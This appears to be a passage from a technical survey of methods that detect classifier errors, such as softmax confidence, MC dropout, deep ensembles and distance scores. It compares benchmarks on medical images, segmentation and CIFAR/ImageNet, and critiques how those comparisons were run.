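The loss is large enough to reverse comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with the ViT, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 1.48, much better than the MSP at 32 bits but worse than the MSP at 64. On BREEDS, the maximum logit had 3.49, again between the MSP's two values. Neither score uses the softmax, so this rounding does not affect them. Earlier studies that compared such scores with a 32-bit MSP may therefore have understated the baseline's performance, especially with accurate pretrained networks. Jaeger and colleagues extend this concern to the literature on detecting unfamiliar inputs. With the CNNs, the effect at 32 bits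 was marginal, so rounding does not explain the older results on small convolutional networks.

They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, the gaps of 18 and 25 become 9 and 12.5, and the MSPs differ from 1 by $1.2\times10^{-4}$ and $3.7\times10^{-6}$, which 32 bits can represent. Another option is to rank by the summed probabilities of all the other classes, since floating-point numbers are far more precise near 0 than near 1.

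Dividing the logits by a temperature can change how the MSP ranks predictions when there are more than two classes, but the effect seems small in practice. Traub and colleagues included a temperature-scaled score whose AUGRC was within 0.5% of the MSP's on the ordinary test sets of iWildCam, BREEDS, CAMELYON, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They call it a maximum logit score, but it is almost certainly the MSP after scaling. Dividing every logit by the same constant cannot change the order of the maximum logits, yet on iWildCam the score's AUGRC was 48.2 and the maximum logit's was 60.3.

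### What a fair comparison has to fix

The MSP, entropy, maximum logit, ConfidNet and feature distances can all use the same trained classifier. Accuracy is then equal, so by the formula above, failure AUROC and AUGRC rank them in the same order. Dropout averaging, ensembles and new training losses change the predictions, so a fair test of them needs to report both accuracy and a measure that takes it into account. It also needs a baseline trained the same way, because dropout during training can itself change the MSP.

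Jaeger and colleagues tried four to seven settings per dataset for the Deep Gamblers loss and only two for the plain MSP. Their Deep Gamblers network had an error rate of 0.54% at 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, against 0.66% in the original paper, mostly because their classifier was better. For ConfidNet, the original procedure of picking the best epoch at three stages was unreliable with 1,000 validation images, so they used the last epoch, which did better.

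Ashukha and colleagues found a similar imbalance in comparisons by log-likelihood, which depends heavily on the softmax temperature. When they gave each method its best temperature, the Bayesian networks' lead over ordinary ones shrank considerably. With three architectures, ordinary networks in most cases matched MC dropout, a Laplace approximation and variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights during training. Log-likelihood measures more than error ranking, but the result shows that a method can seem better because one of its rivals' parameters was left untuned.

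Jaeger and colleagues trained a ViT on CIFAR-100 five times and tested whether it could separate CIFAR-10 images from familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 91.1% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and the maximum softmax probability had 89.0% with 5.0. The gap of about two points is far smaller than the variation between runs. The best Mahalanobis run reached 95.2%, close to the 95.5% reported in the paper that proposed this use of the score. That paper does not state how many runs were made or how the reported result was selected.

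**Tied scores.** Rounding produces ties, which some AURC code has handled badly. An implementation by Geifman and colleagues gives each prediction its own step on the curve even when many share a confidence, so the result depends on their arbitrary order. If 100 predictions tie for the highest confidence and one is wrong, their selective risks sum to 5.19 when the error comes first and 0.01 when it comes last. *ShiftGuard* uses the expected risk under a random order within the tied group, which gives a sum of 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that code by Corbière and colleagues dropped the risk to zero beyond the last distinct score, which favoured methods that give many predictions the same top confidence. The version by Jaeger and colleagues holds the risk constant there.

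Traub and colleagues compared each pair of scores with a signed-rank test across the 500 resamples, corrected for the number of comparisons, and concluded that both rankings were stable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because drawing more resamples adds no data but makes any consistent difference look more significant, however small. The test also averages over the training runs beforehand, so it does not capture how much a newly trained network might differ. Traub and colleagues advise caution about choosing a single best score from the ranking alone.

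## Benchmarks on medical images

Two studies of the same retina scans reached different conclusions about Bayesian methods. Only one of them used a softmax baseline from a network that was also trained with dropout, which a fair test of dropout averaging requires.

### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores: the softmax probability of the predicted class, DOCTOR, MC dropout, a Laplace approximation, SWAG, DUQ, Trust Score, ConfidNet and ensembles of three networks. They used six public datasets, ranging from tiny image patches to detailed retina photographs.

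| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pixels | Single network | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | abdominal CT slices | 11 | 28 × 28 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 92.1 |
| PathMNIST | colon tissue | 9 | 28 × 28 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 85.3 |
| TissueMNIST | kidney cells | 8 | 28 × 28 | 66.3 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| BUSI | breast ultrasound | 3 | 224 × 224 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| RSNA | chest X-rays, pneumonia or not | 2 | 224 × 224 | 87.1 | 87.3 | 87.7 |
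| EyePACS | retina scans, sight-threatening disease or not | 2 | 512 × 512 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 91.8 |

The last three columns give accuracy in per cent for the first four datasets and diagnostic AUROC for the two-class datasets. Diagnostic AUROC is the chance that a random diseased image gets a higher disease probability than a random healthy one. It measures diagnostic performance, not error detection.

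Bernhardt and colleagues trained each network from five random seeds, with a dropout layer after every weight layer. They kept dropout on at test time only for the MC dropout score, which used ten passes. The softmax baseline and MC dropout therefore used the same weights, whereas in FD-Shifts they did so on only some datasets.

No score consistently beat the softmax baseline across the six datasets on either measure, failure AUROC or the share of missed errors. The result also held for two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, though SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ took too much computation to include in that check. A score could still beat the baseline on a single dataset, but some of those wins would be hard to confirm. The BUSI test set, for example, has about 156 images, so a network with 74% accuracy gets only about 41 wrong.

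Ensembles improved classification on every dataset, though only slightly on BUSI, but did not consistently rank errors better. A hospital would still benefit from the better classification. If the single network and the ensemble both had a failure AUROC of 0.75 on TissueMNIST, the rise in accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% would lower the AUGRC from 113 to 105 on the scale of 1,000, by the formula of Traub and colleagues. An ensemble's failure AUROC can also fall because the ensemble corrects easily detected errors. The five ensembles per dataset were different trios drawn from the same five networks, so any two shared at least one member. The spread between them therefore understates how much newly trained ensembles would differ.

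The Bayesian methods in this comparison perturbed the network only slightly. The dropout rate was 10%, chosen on validation data, and the Laplace approximation covered only the last layer's weights. Neither method changed the classification results in the table by more than 0.6 points. Perturbations this small leave little room for averaging to improve the results, and using more than ten passes brought no notable gain. Bernhardt and colleagues could not find settings that made DUQ competitive on BUSI, where its accuracy was 56.1%, or on EyePACS, where its diagnostic AUROC was 73.0%. Its results on those datasets are therefore weak evidence about distance-based confidence in general.

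Trust Score did well on some datasets but much worse than the baseline on TissueMNIST and the chest X-rays. In plots of the networks' internal features, the classes overlapped more on these two datasets. Where classes overlap, the two distances that Trust Score compares are small and similar, so their ratio stays near 1 and depends on which examples lie nearby.

Every dataset had a failure AUROC above 0.75, well above chance. Even so, Bernhardt and colleagues warn that the filters still missed a very high share of errors on most datasets at a false-alarm rate of 20%. As a rough guide, if the scores of correct and wrong predictions follow normal curves of equal width, a filter with a failure AUROC of 0.75 accepts about 46% of the errors when it rejects 20% of the correct predictions. Reducing the accepted errors to 20% would require a failure AUROC of about 0.88.

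### Retina scans and the missing dropout baseline

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, judged Bayesian methods more favourably. They also used the EyePACS scans and a ResNet-50. For each method they tried at least 32 training configurations, picked the best on validation data and retrained it from six seeds. They simulated a clinic that refers the scans with the highest predictive entropy to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest. With two classes, these are also the scans with the lowest MSP.

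The baseline is a single network trained without dropout. The study compares it with MC dropout, ensembles of three such networks, and four versions of variational inference. The last column of the table, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of a network's errors that remain after the clinic refers half of the scans. Random referral would leave 50% of the errors.

| Method | Diagnostic AUROC | Accuracy, all scans | Accuracy, half referred | Errors that remain |
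|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.4% | 88.6% | 95.9% | 18% |
| MC dropout | 91.4% | 90.9% | 97.4% | 14% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 90.3% | 97.2% | 14% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5% | 89.8% | 96.4% | 18% |
| Rank-1 variational inference | 85.6% | 87.7% | 95.3% | 19% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 83.3% | 85.7% | 94.5% | 19% |
| Radial variational inference | 83.2% | 74.2% | 81.8% | 35% |

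MC dropout did best among the single-network methods at every referral rate in this test. Three of the four variational methods did worse than the baseline, both before and after referral, so the results support only some approximations to Bayesian inference.

Bernhardt and colleagues object to comparing a network that uses dropout in training and repeated passes at test time with a network trained without dropout. Dropout during training is a form of regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, so it can make the network a better classifier even with one ordinary pass at test time. The comparison mixes that benefit with whatever the repeated passes contribute.

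Their results support the objection. On the same scans, with the same architecture, switching dropout on at test time left the diagnostic AUROC at 89.9%. In Band and colleagues' study, the dropout method was 4 points ahead of the baseline before any referral. Most of that lead probably came from training, through the regularisation, the separate search for settings, or both, rather than from repeated passes. This is uncertain because Band and colleagues tuned the dropout rate separately and may have used a higher one. A single ordinary pass through their dropout-trained network would settle the question, but none of the study's twelve entries tests this.

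The objection cannot explain the result for the deep ensemble. Its members are the same kind of dropout-free network as the baseline, yet accuracy rose by 1.7 points and the share of errors that remained fell from 18% to 14%. Bernhardt and colleagues also found that an ensemble classified these scans better, with a diagnostic AUROC 1.9 points higher. The two studies' findings are therefore closer than their conclusions. Band and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions that remain, which improves with a better classifier, while Bernhardt and colleagues used measures meant to isolate the ranking.

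The two studies also count different errors. Bernhardt and colleagues set the decision threshold so that the classifier called 20% of the healthy validation scans diseased. About 81% of the test scans are healthy, so false alarms alone should make up about 16% of all predictions. The baseline of Band and colleagues misclassified only 11.4% of scans in total. Even with identical images, a score can detect one set of errors well and the other less well.

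The difference in training probably accounts for most of MC dropout's lead in classification. It is still unclear how much of the method's better ranking comes from the repeated passes.

Band and colleagues also tested two shifts. For the first, they trained networks on scans with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 scans with severe disease. The correct label for all of these is diseased, so accuracy is the share of them the network detects. The baseline detected 74.4%, the deep ensemble 74.5% and MC dropout 86.4%. The ensemble, whose networks were trained without dropout, barely improved on the baseline, which again suggests that MC dropout's advantage comes from training with dropout. When Band and colleagues tuned each method using some scans of severe disease, the baseline rose to 81.5% and MC dropout to 87.5%. Better tuning alone halved the gap from 12 points to 6.

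The second shift moved the networks from American scans to 2,929 scans from India, taken with different equipment. The ordering of the methods changed.

| Accuracy on the Indian scans | All scans | Half referred | 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

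The baseline's most confident 30% of predictions were no more accurate than its predictions overall, so a clinic that used its confidence to refer the other 70% to doctors would not have improved accuracy on the scans it kept. Mean-field variational inference, one of the weakest methods on American scans, was the most accurate of these four at 70% referral and came within 0.3 points of the deep ensemble when half of the scans were referred. Diagnostic AUROC did not reveal the baseline's problem, since it was higher on the Indian scans (92.2%) than on the American ones (87.4%). A team that checked only this figure might have approved the system.

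### Other hospitals, new lesion types and artefacts

Bernhardt and colleagues set out to test errors on data like the training data. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added distribution shifts to four medical datasets and, as in FD-Shifts, used AURC to evaluate the classifier and its confidence score together. They trained all their networks with dropout, so the difference between the plain and the dropout-averaged MSP should come from the dropout passes at test time.

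The tests used three kinds of shift. Corruptions change brightness, add noise or motion blur, or warp the image. Acquisition shifts use images from another source, such as a different hospital or a later batch of microscope slides. Manifestation shifts introduce forms of a disease that were missing from the training data, such as lung nodules with a spiky outline. The table gives AURC in per cent, so 15.3 here would be 153 on the scale of 1,000. Each value is an average of three runs.

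| Test images | MSP | Dropout-averaged MSP | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor | Deep Gamblers, dropout-averaged MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, ordinary | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Chest X-rays, other source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 | 24.4 |
| Skin lesions, ordinary | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.801 | 0.611 |
| Skin lesions, new types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 | 50.1 |
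| Cell microscopy, ordinary | 13.3 | 12.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 7.46 |
| Cell microscopy, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| Lung nodules, ordinary | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.99 | 3.97 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 | 12.9 |

Bungert and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures and that the dropout-averaged MSP is the best score overall. In the nine tests outside dermoscopy, which include corrupted images, dropout averaging lowered the AURC in eight, by 2% to 13%, and raised it by about 2% in the other, on corrupted microscopy images. Because AURC includes accuracy, some of the improvement may come from better classification.

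The dermoscopy results look wrong. The plain MSP, the dropout-averaged MSP and three entropy scores have the same AURC to three digits on each of the four tests. With two classes, the MSP and the entropy of the same output must give the same AURC, but repeated dropout passes should change the values at least slightly. On the lung nodules, also a two-class task, the expected entropy differs from the dropout-averaged MSP. Dropout was probably inactive at test time in the dermoscopy network, in which case these four tests don't measure its effect.

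The Deep Gamblers reservation score had a lower AURC than both MSP versions on ordinary microscopy images (10.6) and lung nodules (4.94), though it was much worse on ordinary chest X-rays (19.4). Bungert and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that earlier methods fail to beat the softmax baselines even in the settings they were designed for, such as ordinary test images for ConfidNet and the reservation score.

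Several methods gained on ordinary images and lost the gain under a shift. Deep Gamblers training cut the MSP's AURC by 41% on ordinary lung nodules, but was slightly worse than the MSP on new types of nodule. The DeVries and Taylor score went from 25% better than the MSP to 67% worse. Some results also reversed within one kind of shift, which averages don't show. The DeVries and Taylor score was the best when the skin images came from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, but fell short when they came from a hospital in Barcelona. On the chest X-rays, dropout averaging helped on brightened images and hurt on darkened ones. Validating a score at one new hospital therefore gives little basis for expecting it to work at another.

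Some of these failures cannot be detected by any score computed from the network's output. Bungert and colleagues inspected individual images and found malignant skin lesions from a new clinic that were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. The network placed them deep among the benign examples and confidently missed the cancers. Pearce and colleagues measured the same kind of feature overlap on ordinary photographs.

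Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, isolated a single cause of shift by training networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound scans without annotations, then testing them on images that contained these artefacts. They used two architectures on each dataset. In each of the four tests, the failure AUROCs of the MSP, MC dropout with 100 passes and a deep ensemble were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. All the AUROCs were poor, between 61.8% and 66.4%.

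On the skin photographs with a ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance recognised images containing a ruler with an AUROC of 76.9%, while the MSP was at chance (49.3%). The MSP was better at separating correct from wrong diagnoses, with 64.0% against 62.1% on the skin photographs and 66.3% against 52.7% on the ultrasound scans. The maximum logit, which needs no extra training, clearly beat the MSP on the ultrasound scans, reaching 69.7% with the ResNet-18.

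Anthony and Kamnitsas then edited the artefact out of each image and ran the network again. Some diagnoses were correct only when the artefact was present, and these cases made up a larger share of the accepted images with artefacts after filtering by the MSP. Failure AUROC counts them as successes, so a high score can overstate how safe a system is, since the accidental link between ruler and diagnosis may not hold in another clinic. Anthony and Kamnitsas propose filtering by the Mahalanobis distance first and then by the MSP, which left more accurate predictions and fewer images with artefacts but rejected more cases.

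*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on brain signals rather than images. The classifiers used scalp electrode recordings to predict which movement a person was imagining. The researchers left one movement out of training and checked whether the scores could detect it. MC dropout did best, but many of the methods were ineffective because the signals are so noisy that, for many people, the classifiers were more uncertain about the familiar movements than the unfamiliar one. The task was to detect an unknown class, so the result does not show that MC dropout would be better at ranking ordinary misclassifications.

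### Segmentation: one decision about many pixels

A segmentation network labels every pixel of a scan, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. Failure detection usually applies to the whole scan, because a doctor planning radiotherapy needs to know whether to use the outline or redraw it. A classifier makes one decision per image, and its softmax output describes that decision. A segmentation network produces a softmax output for each pixel, so researchers have to choose how to combine them into one score for the scan.

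Nor is there an obvious definition of failure. An outline can be nearly right. The usual measure of quality is the Dice score, which compares the predicted region $A$ with the true region $B$:

$$\text{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The Dice score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that do not overlap. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) uses $1 - \text{Dice}$ as the risk, which is continuous rather than simply right or wrong. Failure AUROC needs a cut-off between success and failure, which many datasets lack, so the paper grades detectors by AURC.

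They use an example to show why a measure of rank correlation would be unsuitable. Four scans have risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, and the confidence score orders them perfectly. Swapping the first two lowers the rank correlation by the same amount as swapping the last two. AURC, computed as the mean of the four selective risks, rises by 0.10 in the first case and by less than 0.002 in the second. The first swap is the one that matters, because it makes a poor outline the most trusted of the four.

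The simplest way to combine pixel confidences is to average them, but this can give a large object low confidence merely because it is large. Networks are often unsure about the exact edge of an object, and a large object has a long edge. Averaging can also hide a serious mistake. If a tumour covers 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel scan, a network that outlines it and one that finds nothing agree on 99.9% of pixels, and the average confidence can stay close to 1 for both.

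A different score compares the outlines directly. With $M$ predicted masks $y_1, \dots, y_M$, it is the average Dice score over all pairs:

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{Dice}(y_i, y_j)$$

In the example, the two outlines have a Dice score of 0, which immediately flags the scan. An ensemble of five networks gives ten pairs of outlines to compare.

Zenk and colleagues compared the pairwise Dice score between ensemble members with many alternatives on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with Covid-19. The alternatives included average pixel entropy, averages that leave out the edges, the confidence of the least confident patch, regression models trained to predict the Dice score, and the Mahalanobis distance. Most test sets contained a shift, such as scanners from other manufacturers or patients from other institutions. They report that the pairwise Dice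 score consistently performed best and recommend it as a baseline.

This is the strongest medical result in favour of ensembles, but part of the benefit may come from the ensemble's better outlines, which AURC also rewards. For this reason, Zenk and colleagues highlight any comparison between scores that rest on different segmentation models. The result is compatible with the weak performance of mutual information in classification, where networks can agree that a label is uncertain. Two segmentation networks that are unsure where a tumour ends will often draw different outlines, so their uncertainty appears as disagreement, on the same scale as the error that matters to the doctor. The score still fails when all five networks make the same mistake, such as missing the tumour, because their masks then match and the scan is not flagged.

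## Comparisons with deep ensembles

Much of the case for the MSP rests on FD-Shifts, which did not test deep ensembles. The closest method it tested was MC dropout, and those results may not apply to separately trained networks.

In the medical studies, ensembles of three networks classified more accurately, but the evidence was mixed on whether they also ranked errors better. Studies on ordinary photographs also test larger ensembles and approximations that need less compute, but they often measure how well a method detects unfamiliar images instead of errors.

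### Fewer errors and better-ranked errors

An ensemble can make fewer errors than one network, and it can give the remaining errors lower confidence. Suppose a two-class network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.95, and two other networks give that class 0.30 and 0.20. The average is 0.48, so the ensemble picks the right class. If the other two had given 0.40 and 0.35, the average would be 0.57. The ensemble would still be wrong, but a confidence threshold of 0.7 would reject its prediction, while the first network's prediction would have been accepted.

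Most comparisons establish that deep ensembles improve accuracy, but not that they improve failure AUROC. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs with five random seeds. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) trained networks on 266 ImageNet classes. Both studies found that ensembles classify more accurately.

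| Test | Errors, one network | Errors, ensemble | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Zamyatin and colleagues) | 5.9% | 4.8% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 with the strongest corruptions (Zamyatin and colleagues) | 44.2% | 42.5% | 4% |
| 266 ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz) | 28.2% | 25.5% | 10% |
| 266 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz) | 23.8% | 21.8% | 8% |
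| Retina scans, ResNet-50 (Band and colleagues) | 11.4% | 9.7% | 15% |

The AUGRC formula gives the benefit of the corrected errors. Suppose the single network on CIFAR-10 has a failure AUROC of 94%, close to the FD-Shifts result for a convolutional network. If the ensemble ranks its errors equally well, its AUGRC is 3.9 on the scale of 1,000, against 5.1 for the single network. The ensemble's failure AUROC could fall to about 91.4% before this advantage disappeared. An ensemble can therefore be the better filter even if its softmax output ranks its own errors slightly less well.

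### A test at ImageNet scale

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz built a test-bed called UIMNET because earlier work had used small images and had often taken its unfamiliar images from a different dataset. They used a pretrained network to compute the average features of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then clustered the averages into a tree. They trained classifiers on 266 classes from one side of the root and used 266 classes from the other side as unseen ones. As in Yang and colleagues' test set, the known and unseen classes come from the same image source, but here the two groups are very different. Based on the classes' ImageNet identifiers, the unseen ones are all animals and the known ones are mostly man-made objects.

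They trained eight kinds of classifier with five hyperparameter settings each, on three random splits of the data. The single network in each comparison is the best of the five by validation log-likelihood, which makes it a fairly strong baseline. The ensemble averages all five, so a team that has already searched through five settings can build it without further training.

The table gives the main results for ResNet-50 without temperature scaling. A MIMO (multiple-input, multiple-output) network learns to label several images at once. At test time it receives copies of one image and averages its outputs, so it works as a small ensemble in a single pass. The last column uses a threshold that rejects about 5% of images from known classes.

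| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC for unseen classes, MSP | AUROC for unseen classes, entropy | Unseen-class images rejected, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 76.2% | 84.6% | 86.9% | 38.2% |
| Five ordinary networks | 78.2% | 85.6% | 87.4% | 37.5% |
| One MIMO network | 76.8% | 84.7% | 87.1% | 40.3% |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 76.4% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 35.7% |

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz conclude that ensembles of ordinary classifiers and single MIMO classifiers are the two best options. The table supports this ranking, but the margins are small. The ensemble's AUROC was one point higher than the single network's with the MSP as the score, and half a point higher with entropy. They also write that ensembling improved every measure of unseen-class detection for all classifiers except MIMO. At the fixed threshold, however, the ensemble rejected slightly fewer unseen-class images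 than the single network did. MIMO's lead there was about two points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 over the three splits.

Replacing the MSP with entropy on the single network, which requires no extra training, raised the AUROC by 2.3 points, more than adding four networks did. This finding applies to unseen classes but not to ordinary errors, for which the two scores had the same failure AUROC on CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts.

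UIMNET did not measure failure detection within the known classes. The ensemble was two percentage points more accurate, but the study cannot show whether it was better at detecting the errors it still made.

Averaging five MIMO networks lowered the entropy AUROC from 87.1% to 85.8% and left accuracy almost unchanged, probably because some of the randomly drawn settings were poor. Weak members may also have lowered the ordinary ensemble's scores, in which case UIMNET understates how well five well-tuned networks can perform.

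The recommendation to calibrate the ensemble has less support. Temperature scaling lowered the ordinary ensemble's entropy AUROC from 87.4% to 86.4% and raised its calibration error from 0.030 to 0.034.

### Averaging the outputs against measuring disagreement

Users of an ensemble can score its predictions by the averaged softmax output or by how much the members disagree, measured as mutual information. FD-Shifts did not settle whether disagreement among separately trained networks is more useful than disagreement among dropout samples, but UIMNET's results for unseen classes answer much of that question.

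| Score | AUROC, ResNet-18 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Unseen-class images rejected, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average of five networks | 83.1% | 87.4% | 37.5% |
| MSP of the average of five networks | 81.9% | 85.6% | 34.2% |
| Mutual information of five networks | 76.8% | 79.2% | 14.4% |
| MSP of one network | 79.5% | 84.6% | 33.6% |

Disagreement among five networks detected failures less well than the MSP of a single network, but far better than disagreement among ten dropout passes of a ResNet-50, which had an AUROC of 52.3%, barely above chance. Separately trained networks disagree in a more informative way than dropout samples, but their average output is more useful for detecting failures than their disagreement.

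One plausible reason is that the networks can all make similarly uncertain predictions, as five networks trained only on objects might for an image of a dog. Mutual information should do even worse at detecting ordinary errors, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the data.

In the CIFAR-10 ensemble of Zamyatin and colleagues, mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks, was on average 7.5 times as high on house numbers as on ordinary test images, while entropy was 6.1 times as high. The larger ratio does not establish that mutual information detects house numbers better, because detection depends on how much the scores for the two sets of images overlap.

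### Ensembles that share one set of weights

Five networks need five times the storage of one, so researchers have looked for ways to fit an ensemble into a single network. BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix $W$ for each layer and gives member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top ,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each member therefore rescales the rows and columns of the same matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate members need about 1,049,000 weights, and BatchEnsemble needs about 266,000.

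BatchEnsemble saves parameters by making each member from one shared weight matrix $W$, rescaling only its rows and columns. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weights it can reach are a vanishingly small part (a set of measure zero) of what separate networks can reach. For example, if $W$ has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, the product of the diagonal entries divided by the product of the other two is $4/6$. Rescaling a row or column multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same number, so every member has the ratio $4/6$. No member can have all four entries equal to 1, because its ratio would be 1.

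Zamyatin and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the mutual information divided by the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the share of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the individual predictions.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy, strongest corruptions | AUROC, house numbers | Uncertainty due to disagreement, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
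| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 89.3% | none |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 88.4% | 18% |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 92.4% | 27% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 88.8% | 2% |

BatchEnsemble behaved like a single network on every measure. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, with a small network and four members, the members almost never predicted different classes and their weights pointed in nearly the same direction, which may explain this. These benchmarks do not measure failure detection, but the last column is relevant to it because averaging can reorder predictions only where the members disagree. BatchEnsemble's averaged MSP should therefore rank errors almost exactly as one member's MSP does.

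Zamyatin and colleagues used modest networks and short training. Wen and colleagues, who proposed BatchEnsemble, had reported stronger results with wider and deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute much of that gain to the larger networks, but they did not repeat the experiments at that scale. They also describe MC dropout's gains as similar to an ensemble's. That holds for calibration and corrupted images, but dropout was slightly less accurate than the single network on ordinary images and no better at detecting house numbers.

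### A single pass against five networks

*Courtroom Analogy* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) reports the most direct recent figures on error detection and proposes a single-pass method called MoDEX. MoDEX is a form of evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities instead of the probabilities alone. It mixes one such distribution per class, computes the average prediction by formula without sampling, and uses the entropy of that average as its error-detection score.

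On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five separately trained networks reached an accuracy of 92.55% and MoDEX reached 92.46%. For error detection, Yoon and Kim report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) with correct predictions as the positive class, which was 99.32 for the ensemble and 99.18 for MoDEX.

The gap between the ensemble and MoDEX looks negligible partly because even a random ranking would score about 92.5 on this measure, the percentage of predictions that are correct. The ensemble falls 0.68 short of a perfect 100 and MoDEX falls 0.82 short, so the ensemble's shortfall is 17% smaller.

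Accuracy explains little of this difference. When errors are rare and ranking quality is unchanged, the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to the number of errors. The ensemble made about 1% fewer errors, which would account for only 0.01 of the 0.14 gap. The rest must come from better ranking, making this one of the few results in which an ensemble's advantage lies almost entirely in how it orders its predictions.

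This comparison comes from the paper that introduces MoDEX, not an independent benchmark. Papers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the ensemble's lead may be underestimated. More importantly for the case for softmax, Yoon and Kim's main comparison of error detection on CIFAR-10 omits the MSP of an ordinary network, which they use as a baseline only for detecting corrupted images. Their figures show that the ensemble of five networks ranks errors slightly better than MoDEX, but not how much either improves on plain softmax.

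MC dropout scored 98.86 in the same comparison, with an accuracy of 90.16%. Yoon and Kim took that result from earlier papers, and its standard deviation of 0.6 is larger than the gap between the MC dropout and ensemble scores.

### Comparing at equal compute

A fair comparison for an ensemble is a single network that uses the same amount of computation. UIMNET allows a rough version of this test because it includes both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which by the usual counts need about 1.8 billion and 4 billion multiplications per image at this resolution.

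The last column gives the AUGRC calculated with an assumed failure AUROC of 87% for every classifier, roughly what the MSP reached on CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts. It therefore shows the effect of accuracy alone.

| Classifier | Multiplications per image | Accuracy | AUROC for unseen classes, MSP | AUGRC × 1,000 at equal ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 1.8 billion | 71.8% | 79.5% | 66 |
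| Five ResNet-18s | 9 billion | 74.5% | 81.9% | 57 |
| One ResNet-50 | 4 billion | 76.2% | 84.6% | 52 |
| Five ResNet-50s | 20 billion | 78.2% | 85.6% | 46 |

A single ResNet-50 beat five ResNet-18s with less than half the computation, so for someone starting with the small network, enlarging it is a better first use of extra computation than ensembling it. Five ResNet-50s were better than one, but Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained no larger single network, so we can't tell whether one would match the ensemble at the same 20 billion multiplications. Zamyatin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that enlarging a network and adding ensemble members bring different benefits for the same number of parameters.

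Multiplication counts are also an imperfect measure of running time. Yoon and Kim timed several methods on a consumer graphics card, using the same 16-layer network and batches of 64 CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Time per batch | Trained networks to store |
|---|---|---|
| Standard evidential network, one pass | 12.5 ms | 1 |
| MoDEX, one pass | 13.9 ms | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 34.9 ms | 5 |
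| MC dropout, ten passes | 59.9 ms | 1 |

The ensemble took 2.8 times as long as the standard evidential network, not five times, probably because some of the work is the same however many networks run. It was also faster than ten dropout passes. An ensemble's disadvantage relative to dropout is therefore the extra training and storage. A system that trains once and then makes millions of predictions would need less computation with an ensemble, contrary to the usual description of dropout as the less demanding option.

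A cascade can further reduce the average compute. It runs one network on every input, accepts the prediction if its MSP is high, and runs the other four networks only on the remaining inputs. If it accepts the first network's prediction on 70% of inputs, it runs an average of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.2$ networks per input.

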